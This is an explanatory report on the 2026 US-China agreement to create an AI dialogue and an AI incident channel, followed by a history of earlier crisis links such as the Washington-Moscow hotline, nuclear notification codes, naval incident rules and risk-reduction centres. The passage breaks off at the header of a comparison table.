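Before September 2026, the United States and China had held one round of official talks devoted to AI and reached one specific understanding, about nuclear weapons. The incident channel is their first arrangement for dealing with an AI emergency.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the Chinese foreign ministry brought the agencies for science, planning, industry and the internet. In Geopolitechs' view, Washington wanted a specialised talk about managing risk, while Beijing wanted another way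 to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done.

The 2024 talks went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), citing four people who attended, reports that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and that Chinese officials dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic. In public, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest. Dismissing worries about runaway AI was less odd in 2024 than it would be now, since AI agents could then do very little on their own.

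Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still sort the radar and satellite data used to warn a president of an attack, and a president with ten minutes to respond would depend heavily on the results. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two sides to identify red lines that both can accept. The Lima statement set one such line, which neither government had shown any wish to cross, and provided no way to check compliance.

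The governments did not meet again on AI for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds the gap remarkable given how fast the technology was advancing and how many incidents had occurred.

### From the Beijing summit to the American proposal

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* describes the dialogue only as an idea that the leaders discussed but did not formalise. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was among those who urged the two powers to talk.

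Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, counts their meeting as the first round of the new dialogue, which would explain why both governments later called the November round the "next" one. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

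When Bessent announced the American proposal for a notification mechanism, he compared AI with other cross-border activity and said that "moving from opaque to more transparency" mattered between the two leading AI powers, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). He did not say which agencies would run the system or what would set off an alert.

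Trump sounded less interested. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, he wrote before the summit that super intelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

### The two official texts

The sentences on AI in the White House fact sheet and in the Chinese ministry's account match almost word for word, but not quite.

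| Point | The White House text, in The Korea Times | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" an "SI Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
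| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

A meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one, so China's commitment on timing was slightly stricter. The difference mattered little once both sides agreed on a date in late November.

The two governments seem to have agreed less on the name than the White House reported. Asked about it, a Chinese spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the wording the United States had chosen, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, but this does not mean that China adopted the wording.

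Both governments promised to hold one more round of talks and create a channel. Neither government's text gives a date for the channel or uses the word "notify" or "warn", although Bessent had proposed a notification mechanism five days earlier. The Chinese side may have objected to a duty to report, or the drafters may have wanted a short sentence.

The promises are also political. They appear in the two governments' summaries of a visit, so a government that dropped them would damage the relationship without breaking a treaty.

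Officials on each side then described the deal in terms of their own policy. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated on X his warning that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. According to Xinhua's Japanese service, Guo said on 28 September that China was ready to keep talking to the United States, and in the same answer he called for a global system of AI governance with the UN at its centre. Washington sees the bilateral talks as a substitute for global governance, while Beijing presents them as a contribution to it. That disagreement need not affect a warning line, but it would surface quickly if one side suggested opening the line to other countries.

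### What the texts leave out

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to trigger contact and what each side would then tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. Governments would handle these very differently. A market crash, for instance, would concern central banks, which already talk to each other.

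The public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent and He led the talks, so the line could end up with the Treasury and the vice premier's staff by default. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department, which routinely handle security crises, led the American side. The choice of offices also affects how well the arrangement would survive a dispute. Officials prepared the November round within the two countries' trade consultations, according to United Daily News, so a breakdown in those consultations could also halt the AI talks.

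**The technical means.** The texts do not say whether the channel is a telephone, an encrypted text link or a list of email addresses.

AI developers hold the logs that would explain an incident, but neither text mentions them. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told The Straits Times that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage whatever the governments set up.

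The Chinese ministry lists a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries separately from the AI channel, which suggests that it regards the channel as civilian, though it doesn't say so. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese text as light on details. A military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, and the Pentagon announced no specific agreements.

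An episode from the spring of 2026 falls between the two arrangements. According to sources cited by TechSpot, American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly suggested that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. The false claim came from a chatbot. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the report and found that AI had generated at least part of it.

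In that case, people trusted a wrong answer, but no AI system escaped anyone's control. It is hard to say whether this was an "AI incident" under the September texts and, if so, whether a civilian official at the Treasury or an officer at the Pentagon should have told Beijing. It is even harder to imagine either of them doing so before the boarding, because nobody yet knew there was an error to report. A Chinese captain who saw the aircraft coming, though, would have given Beijing good reason to use its own line to ask what was going on.

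### Two attempts to say more

On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, proposed a more specific channel in a six-point framework for AI, according to IANS, an Indian news agency. She wants a secure link with Beijing, modelled on the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow, for use when a major AI malfunction, a loss of control over an autonomous system or another serious incident threatens either country's security. These triggers are broad, but they exclude everyday faults that a sector regulator can deal with.

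The rest of Cantwell's framework would help the link work. She asks for federal safety standards, independent audits before release, continuous testing and the reporting of serious failures. Those failure reports would give American officials information to share with Beijing. She also wants to share incident information with allies, which the September agreement does not cover. But the framework is a policy proposal and binds no one unless Congress or the administration acts.

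Bessent gave the administration's fullest account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit. He said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, but that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

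The speech went further than the September texts on two points. Bessent said the channel would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, so he at least still thinks of it as a notification system. He also added testing before release to the agenda. Two weeks later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri made a similar suggestion to Chinese readers in the magazine Caixin, arguing that the next subject should be what developers have to do before they release a system. Comparing test methods is easier than agreeing on requirements, because neither government has to act on what it hears.

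Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the two countries "are establishing" the channel. Seven weeks after the summit, it was still being set up.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting APEC. In the Chinese account, published by the state newspaper Global Times as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The Chinese account did not announce that the incident channel had opened.

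The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

If both governments stand by it, the agreement goes well beyond Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. Bessent also worded it in two ways, saying that humans take part in "any military decisions" and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The second wording would leave an AI system free to choose targets once a general had ordered the operation to begin. Xi's general remark about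 human control is compatible with either.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. A person who approves every recommendation within seconds would still count as "involved".

"We're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us," Trump told reporters at the White House on 20 November, as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was the more surprising announcement because two months earlier he had been reluctant to add guardrails, wanting to preserve the American lead. He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or whom they would bind. At APEC that same week he had opposed "any form of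 globalist regulation", so he evidently distinguishes a deal with Xi from rules made by an international body. Until the White House publishes something, the guardrails are best read as a sign of willingness to keep talking.

### Did the November exchange happen, and does the channel work?

The two governments confirmed 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. American and Chinese officials had worked out the agenda and the list of participants in person and online, according to United Daily News. On 24 November, Caixin still described the round as planned for that month. It is unconfirmed whether the officials met on 27 November and, if so, what they decided.

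The presidents' meeting at APEC in Shenzhen on 19 November does not settle whether the governments kept their promise about "the next exchange". The Korea Times guessed in September that the phrase meant this meeting, but the separate date for officials shows that the governments meant something else.

Neither government had announced a working channel by the time of the Shenzhen summit. Two days before the summit, Bessent's listeners still did not know who would answer a message. The two sides have therefore agreed to a channel but not yet shown that it exists. Setting it up has been slow compared with the five days they took to agree to it, but not given the questions they have to answer, since naming an office means deciding which ministry is responsible for AI.

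### What pulls against it

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and tightened the controls in the week of the summit. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies remotely renting such chips in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so Bessent's Treasury was preparing the AI dialogue and the new restrictions at the same time. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

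Analysts disagree about how Washington should handle this conflict, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening chip export controls in exchange for a safety pact. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, warns that technical talks get harder when Americans publicly describe Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two countries regularly exchange information on testing and risk reduction, without trading concessions, and handle export controls separately.

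Events so far favour the Brookings advice. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the chip rule, and Xi gave Trump a rare airport welcome. If the two countries had made a deal trading chips for safety, every new restriction would have been a reason to cancel the safety part. But Xi had his own reason to be warm. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Trump was his "best option" for stopping further controls. If the controls keep coming, Beijing may have less to gain from protecting the AI talks. It has suspended military contacts with Washington in earlier disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

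American officials also accuse Chinese companies of *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. The Straits Times reports that China rejected the charge as "groundless". The two sides still met to begin their AI dialogue 12 days after the accusation.

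Disputes over distillation could do more harm inside the channel. Washington might regard a large distillation campaign as an AI incident that affects national security, and the September wording would not prevent it from reporting one through the line. Chinese officials would then receive accusations on a link meant for emergencies and might answer the next message more slowly. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects distillation to come up in later meetings of the dialogue, which is a better place for it.

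China's refusal to slow down limits the agreement more than it threatens it. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that would keep it from catching up. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused him of "fearmongering" to help the United States stay ahead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dismissed the same kind of warning as a conspiracy to help China. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger, which gave Chinese officials a reason for suspicion.

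Each government suspects that a slowdown would favour the other, but the channel doesn't require one. Confident in the American lead, Trump said in September that he would "rather not integrate". That confidence may have helped the dialogue. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks it gives Trump more leeway to approve talks. If he is right, American support for the dialogue could weaken as Chinese models catch up. Chan also considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

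## How do direct lines between rival powers work?

Washington and Beijing have not said what form their incident channel will take, but rivals have built such links before. The best-documented one grew out of the Cuban missile crisis and has connected Washington and Moscow since 1963.

### A letter that took twelve hours

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and the US Navy surrounded the island to stop further deliveries. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had no fast way to reach each other. When Khrushchev offered a way out on 26 October, his long letter went to the American embassy in Moscow, where staff translated, encoded and telegraphed it in sections. Nearly 12 hours passed before the State Department had the whole text. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Moscow radio broadcast a second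 letter, adding a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers spent much of that day trying to determine whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or his colleagues had overruled him.

Soviet messages out of Washington were slow too. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled in his memoirs that his embassy sent coded telegrams through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. By 28 October Khrushchev was so worried about delay that he had Moscow radio read out his agreement to withdraw the missiles.

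The idea of a direct line is older than the Cuban Missile Crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed one to American officials. By the summer of 1962 both governments had included better communication between leaders in their draft disarmament treaties, but the Soviet Union would not agree to it separately from the rest of its disarmament programme. In December, after the crisis, the United States proposed a few modest measures that the two sides could adopt one at a time. They signed an agreement on the direct line six months later.

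### How the 1963 link worked

The United States and the Soviet Union set out the design of their direct link in the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) and its annex. The link was "for use in time of emergency". Each government promised to keep its own end running and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither was required to send any. During the negotiations, the United States had argued that it was neither necessary nor desirable to specify in advance every situation in which a leader might use the link.

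The two sides chose text over voice. The original American idea was a telephone, but planners worried that leaders talking live might decide hastily, lose their tempers or phrase something badly, and that interpreters might make mistakes. A written message gives the reader time to consult advisers before answering and exact words to check, which mattered in 1967. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the red telephone people imagine never existed. The American terminal was a set of teleprinters (typewriters that send and receive text over a wire) in the Pentagon.

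Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each leader could be sure what his own message said, and the receiving government could use translators it trusted. If the sender had supplied the translation, an error would have looked like a deliberate choice of words. Each capital needed teleprinters that could print the other's alphabet, so the governments exchanged four sets, with spare parts for a year, free of charge.

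Encryption was harder, because neither government wanted to show the other how it protected its secrets. The United States sold the Soviet Union encoding machines for the link. Each side prepared the key tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered them through its embassy to the terminal at the other end. Both governments could then read the traffic without learning anything about the codes the other used elsewhere.

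Messages travelled by a cable that ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, carried the operators' own communications and could take over if the cable failed. The cable did soon fail, when a Finnish farmer cut it while ploughing. Glenn Nordin, a translator on the American side from 1963 to 1966, confirmed the story in Vergun (2013), *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*.

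Nordin's team of three had two translators, an officer and an enlisted soldier, and a teleprinter operator. The Americans and the Soviets tested the link every hour, day and night. Nordin sent passages from an American geography schoolbook, which tested the machine without offending anyone. On the opening day, the Americans had sent the typing-test sentence about the quick brown fox, and the Soviets had replied with a poetic description of the sun setting over Moscow, according to the Crypto Museum.

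Hourly tests keep the staff in practice and let them find a broken cable before a crisis. The US Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), a secret paper for the White House, says this hourly contact built a professional rapport between the staff at the two terminals, which made the link faster.

According to the same paper, the president approved the text of a message, directly or through one of three senior officials, and the White House passed it to the Pentagon. A duty officer there called back to confirm that the text was genuine and had the president's approval before the operators sent it. A short emergency message could reach Moscow within five minutes. When a message came in, the duty officer alerted the White House, and translators usually needed about ten minutes for an official Soviet text. The Pentagon did not know how the Soviets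 carried a message from their terminal to their leader, but experience suggested that they did it very quickly.

The two governments have modernised the link several times. In 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, and to keep the old circuits until the new ones worked. The Pentagon paper describes the satellite circuits as reliable but still not officially in service in 1977. By then there were also terminals in the White House and in a reserve command centre outside Washington. An agreement in 1984 added the ability to send images, so that a leader could transmit a map. Email, chat and video followed, though text remains the core of the system.

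### The Six-Day War, 1967

Kennedy's staff used the link in November 1963 to officially notify Moscow of his assassination. The superpowers first used it in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, the United States supported Israel, and both had warships in the eastern Mediterranean.

Soviet Premier Aleksei Kosygin's opening message reached the Pentagon at 7:59 in the morning, Washington time. He asked President Lyndon Johnson to use American influence on Israel to stop the fighting. The US State Department's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* notes that Johnson approved his reply at 8:47, the operators sent it at 8:57, and Moscow had it at 8:59. Transmitting the reply took two minutes of that hour, and people spent the rest preparing it. By the end of the war the two leaders had exchanged 19 messages.

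The link settled a dangerous rumour on the second day. Egypt was claiming that American aircraft had joined the Israeli attack, and Soviet newspapers repeated the charge. Johnson replied that Kosygin could check for himself, since "you know where our carriers are". The Soviet government then asked its ships in the area, which reported no American involvement, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats went on denying a story that Moscow no longer believed.

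On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to the scene. Soviet crews who saw them heading towards Egypt could easily have concluded that the United States was entering the war, so he told Kosygin over the link that the planes were only going to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that the government had used the line "for the purpose for which it was invented", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*. This is the clearest documented case of the link preventing a misunderstanding. The link worked because Johnson knew something Kosygin did not, had no reason to hide it, and could explain it in a few sentences.

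The message that most alarmed its readers arrived two days later. Israeli forces were advancing into Syria despite a ceasefire, and Kosygin warned Johnson of a clash between their countries that might lead to "a grave catastrophe". If Israel did not stop, he wrote, the Soviet Union would take whatever steps were necessary, "including military". Johnson's advisers gathered in the White House Situation Room. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, checked the Russian text and confirmed that it included the word "military". While Johnson was out of the room, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked whether to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and Thompson agreed that they should.

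Johnson told Kosygin that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and was about to stop fighting, and asked him to press Syria to do the same. He made no threat in return. The two sides exchanged six messages in a little over three hours before the fighting ended. Thompson concluded that the crisis showed how important it was for the president to keep his cool. A direct line can deliver a threat as quickly as a reassurance, and having Kosygin's message in writing helped Johnson's advisers mainly by letting them verify what he had threatened.

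Simon and Simon doubt that the line helped much over the war as a whole. Neither side used it during the three weeks of rising tension beforehand, when it could have done the most good. Simon and Simon also suspect that Soviet officials drafted Kosygin's opening message before the fighting began and sent it to gain time for their allies, although the Soviet records that might settle this are unavailable.

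A direct line is of limited use when a government acts slowly. The Soviet leadership decided on its position in the early hours of 6 June, but Moscow took another ten hours to send the message. Meanwhile, its UN ambassador was negotiating in New York without new instructions. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer arranged lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened. By the time they met, the leaders had finished their exchange.

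### The October War, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, and the superpowers again supported opposite sides. Much less is public about the link's use in this war. According to the 1977 Pentagon paper, presidents had released only the 1967 messages, and the documents on 1973 came out decades later.

On 23 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the link to accuse Israel of breaking a ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had just arranged, and implied that the Americans knew why. President Richard Nixon replied the same day that the United States would take responsibility for ending Israel's military action. The exchange clarified the American position, but Israeli troops kept encircling an Egyptian army.

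The next night Brezhnev sent the most frightening message of the war, a warning that the Soviet Union might send troops to the region by itself. It came by telephone instead of over the link, with Dobrynin reading it to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. The United States put its forces worldwide on a higher alert, known as DEFCON 3, partly as a signal to Moscow, and sent no explanation over the link. The link was working, but each government had reasons to leave the other worried.

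### A duty to report nuclear accidents

In the 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, the Soviet Union and the United States also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of war. They must also do so if their warning systems detect unidentified objects or if something interferes with those systems. Each country must announce planned missile launches that will extend beyond its territory towards the other.

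The 1963 link lets a leader send a message but leaves the decision to him. The 1971 agreement requires a message when certain events occur. These events are defined narrowly and technically, so an officer can recognise one without judging the other side's intentions. The message is meant to establish that there is no attack, so the sender is not admitting to one.

Even a short message takes time to write, approve and translate, so in 1976 the two governments agreed on six codes to send over the link. Each consists of a word and a number and stands for a full text that both sides already have in both languages:

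- ATOM 111: an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may have involved the detonation of a nuclear weapon.
- ATOM 222: warning systems have detected unidentified objects.
- ATOM 333: something is interfering with warning systems or their communications.
- ATOM 444: a missile without a nuclear warhead has gone off course and may leave the sender's territory.
- ATOM 555: the sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and asks the other side for clarification.
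- ATOM 666: an unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the sender wants to prevent a misreading of its own actions.

ATOM 222, 333 and 555 request clarification, so a government that receives one must urgently send any relevant information it has. If it receives one of the other three codes, it sends the information it considers necessary. The government that sent the code provides details later. The codes took effect in March 1977, and the protocol apparently stayed secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

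The episode in that title took place on 3 October 1979, when an American warning system falsely reported a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, took the call at four in the morning and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought he had left before impact. The Pentagon estimated that a short, freely written message would also take five minutes, so it would have arrived at about the same time as a real missile.

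It is unclear how well the duty has worked, because neither government has published any message it sent under the agreement. In November 1979 a training tape made American screens show a massive Soviet attack, and Brezhnev later wrote to President Jimmy Carter to protest about the danger. Washington evidently had not reassured him first. American officials could have argued that they had found the error too quickly for it to create a risk of war. The case suggests a weakness in the agreement, which leaves that judgement to the country that had the accident, even though that country has the most reason to be embarrassed.

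### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the late 1960s Soviet and American warships and aircraft followed one another closely, sometimes collided, and practised attacks on each other. A hotline between leaders was too slow to help, because the danger arose within seconds between two captains. The two navies negotiated rules of conduct, which Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed in Moscow in 1972 as the Incidents at Sea agreement.

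Under the rules, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, ships must take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and use recognised signals when they manoeuvre close together. They must not simulate attacks or shine lights on the other side's bridge. Pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian vessels.

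When something goes wrong, a navy complains through the naval attaché, the officer who represents the other navy at its embassy. Once a year, delegations from both navies meet to review the incidents. Unlike a hotline, the agreement brings together officers who know the subject and have done the same job, and they can correct a pattern of bad behaviour before it kills anyone.

In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He had an interest in the agreement's success, but he served in an administration deeply suspicious of Moscow. Incidents continued under the agreement, however. According to the Naval Historical Foundation (2022), the United States counted six alleged Soviet violations against one ship, the USS *Harlan County*, in just over a week of April 1980. The United States protested to the Soviet attaché, and after two more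 incidents the head of the navy considered postponing the annual review. Relations were already poor because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The reviews have remained vulnerable to politics in this way. The U.S. Naval Institute reports gaps of several years, though American and Russian officers were still meeting to discuss violations in July 2017. The rules still apply between meetings, and a captain can follow them without any contact between the two governments.

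### Routine messages every day

US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner wanted more than a hotline. In 1983 their working group proposed centres that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, exchange information during crises and discuss US and Soviet nuclear doctrines. The two governments agreed to a much narrower plan in September 1987. Their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry, would transmit the notifications that other agreements required. The Soviet side insisted on keeping the centres strictly to nuclear matters, according to CIA reports cited in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), although American critics suspected the Reagan administration of cutting the plan down.

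The notifications follow fixed formats. For a ballistic missile test, for instance, the sender fills in the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. This leaves little room for tone or misunderstanding. Officials have authorised this kind of message in advance, so the sender doesn't need a minister's approval each time. Staff translate each notification immediately and pass it to the agencies that need it. They also test the line every two hours by contacting their counterparts.

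The American centre handles far more messages than the leaders' link. It exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year and handled about 2,000 a year between 2017 and 2022 under New START, the treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons. It now serves more than 50 other countries as well. This regular traffic means that somebody is there to read an unusual message when it arrives, but it does not prove that the risk of war fell.

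Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare two incidents to show the value of this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the same level as in 1973. The Pentagon's military link to Moscow was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through the centre to explain that the alert was "not directed at Russia" and was due to the emergency. No agreement required him to send it.

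In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a rocket to study the atmosphere. Norway had correctly notified the Russian foreign ministry beforehand, but the Russian government did not pass the notice on to the crews who ran its early-warning radar. The crews reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian centre, which sits in the defence ministry, would have reached the right people. This is plausible, though nobody can test it.

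In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the system to cyber incidents, so that the centres could carry questions and warnings about an intrusion that one side might mistake for an attack by the other. The Obama administration used the centres in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American presidential election, a message closer to an accusation than a notification. The American centre also serves a cyber scheme of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members first used it to report on the SolarWinds attack, a large intrusion through commercial software.

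The cyber traffic has been very small. The centre's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov figures showing 26 cyber notifications from 2017 to 2022, counting both schemes and both directions. A country planning a missile test knows the date and place in advance. But a government that finds an intruder in its network often doesn't know who is responsible, and the government that sent the intruder usually wants to keep it secret. This probably explains much of the difference between the numbers of missile and cyber notifications.

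The centres have also kept operating through the worst period in relations between Washington and Moscow since the Cold War. New START notifications continued at the usual rate in the first year after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and the United States kept sending its own notifications until June. Both sides kept announcing missile launches and testing the line. The two militaries also set up a separate line to avoid clashes over Ukraine, and Russian officers answered the test call, according to The Independent's *US says Russian defence officials picked up test call of ‘deconfliction hotline’*. But New START expired in February 2026, which ended the duty that had produced most of the nuclear messages between the two centres. With fewer messages to exchange, their staff get less of the practice that made the system dependable.

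Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, so she has a stake in the centres' reputation. She and Zhukov nevertheless say that little public evidence links the centres to the absence of accidental war. They point out that whether a message reduces risk depends on who reads it and how that person reacts.

### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

Two further systems connect many countries at once. Governments adopted the first, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and more than 120 states have joined it. It applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and could affect the safety of people in another country. The state where the accident happens must immediately notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of its time, exact place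 and nature. It must then supply details that help those countries protect themselves, such as the likely cause and the weather.

The convention applies to accidents whose effects cross a border, regardless of blame or intention. It covers civilian and military reactors, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Each member names an authority that the others can contact, and the IAEA keeps a contact point open at all hours. A state that doesn't trust its neighbour can therefore send its report to the agency.

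Japan informed the IAEA the same day a tsunami crippled the Fukushima plant in March 2011. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident did not work as well in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium and no government reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied being the source. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident and provides no inspectors to investigate one.

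### The UN's cyber contact directory

The UN's system for cyber incidents requires much less of governments. In 2023 a UN working group on the security of information technology agreed to create a global directory of points of contact, which opened in May 2024. Each participating government names a diplomat and a technical expert whom others can reach about a serious incident. The UN's disarmament office keeps the list and periodically checks that the contacts respond. More than 100 states had joined by 2025.

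The directory helps governments that don't know whom to contact in another country, a problem that a hotline between two capitals does not have. For example, if a power company traces an attack to servers abroad, its government may not know whom to call there. Participation is voluntary, and being listed does not oblige anyone to send a warning or give a substantive answer to a question. The directory has no agreed trigger for its use and no secure line.

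In 2026 responsibility for these talks passed to the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum that replaced the working group. Governments took up the directory and other confidence-building measures on the fourth day of the forum's first substantive meeting, held from 20 to 24 July, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The directory is in operation, but there is little public evidence that governments have used it in a serious incident.

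### The six systems compared

| System | Purpose | Trigger | Form of message | End points | Record of use |
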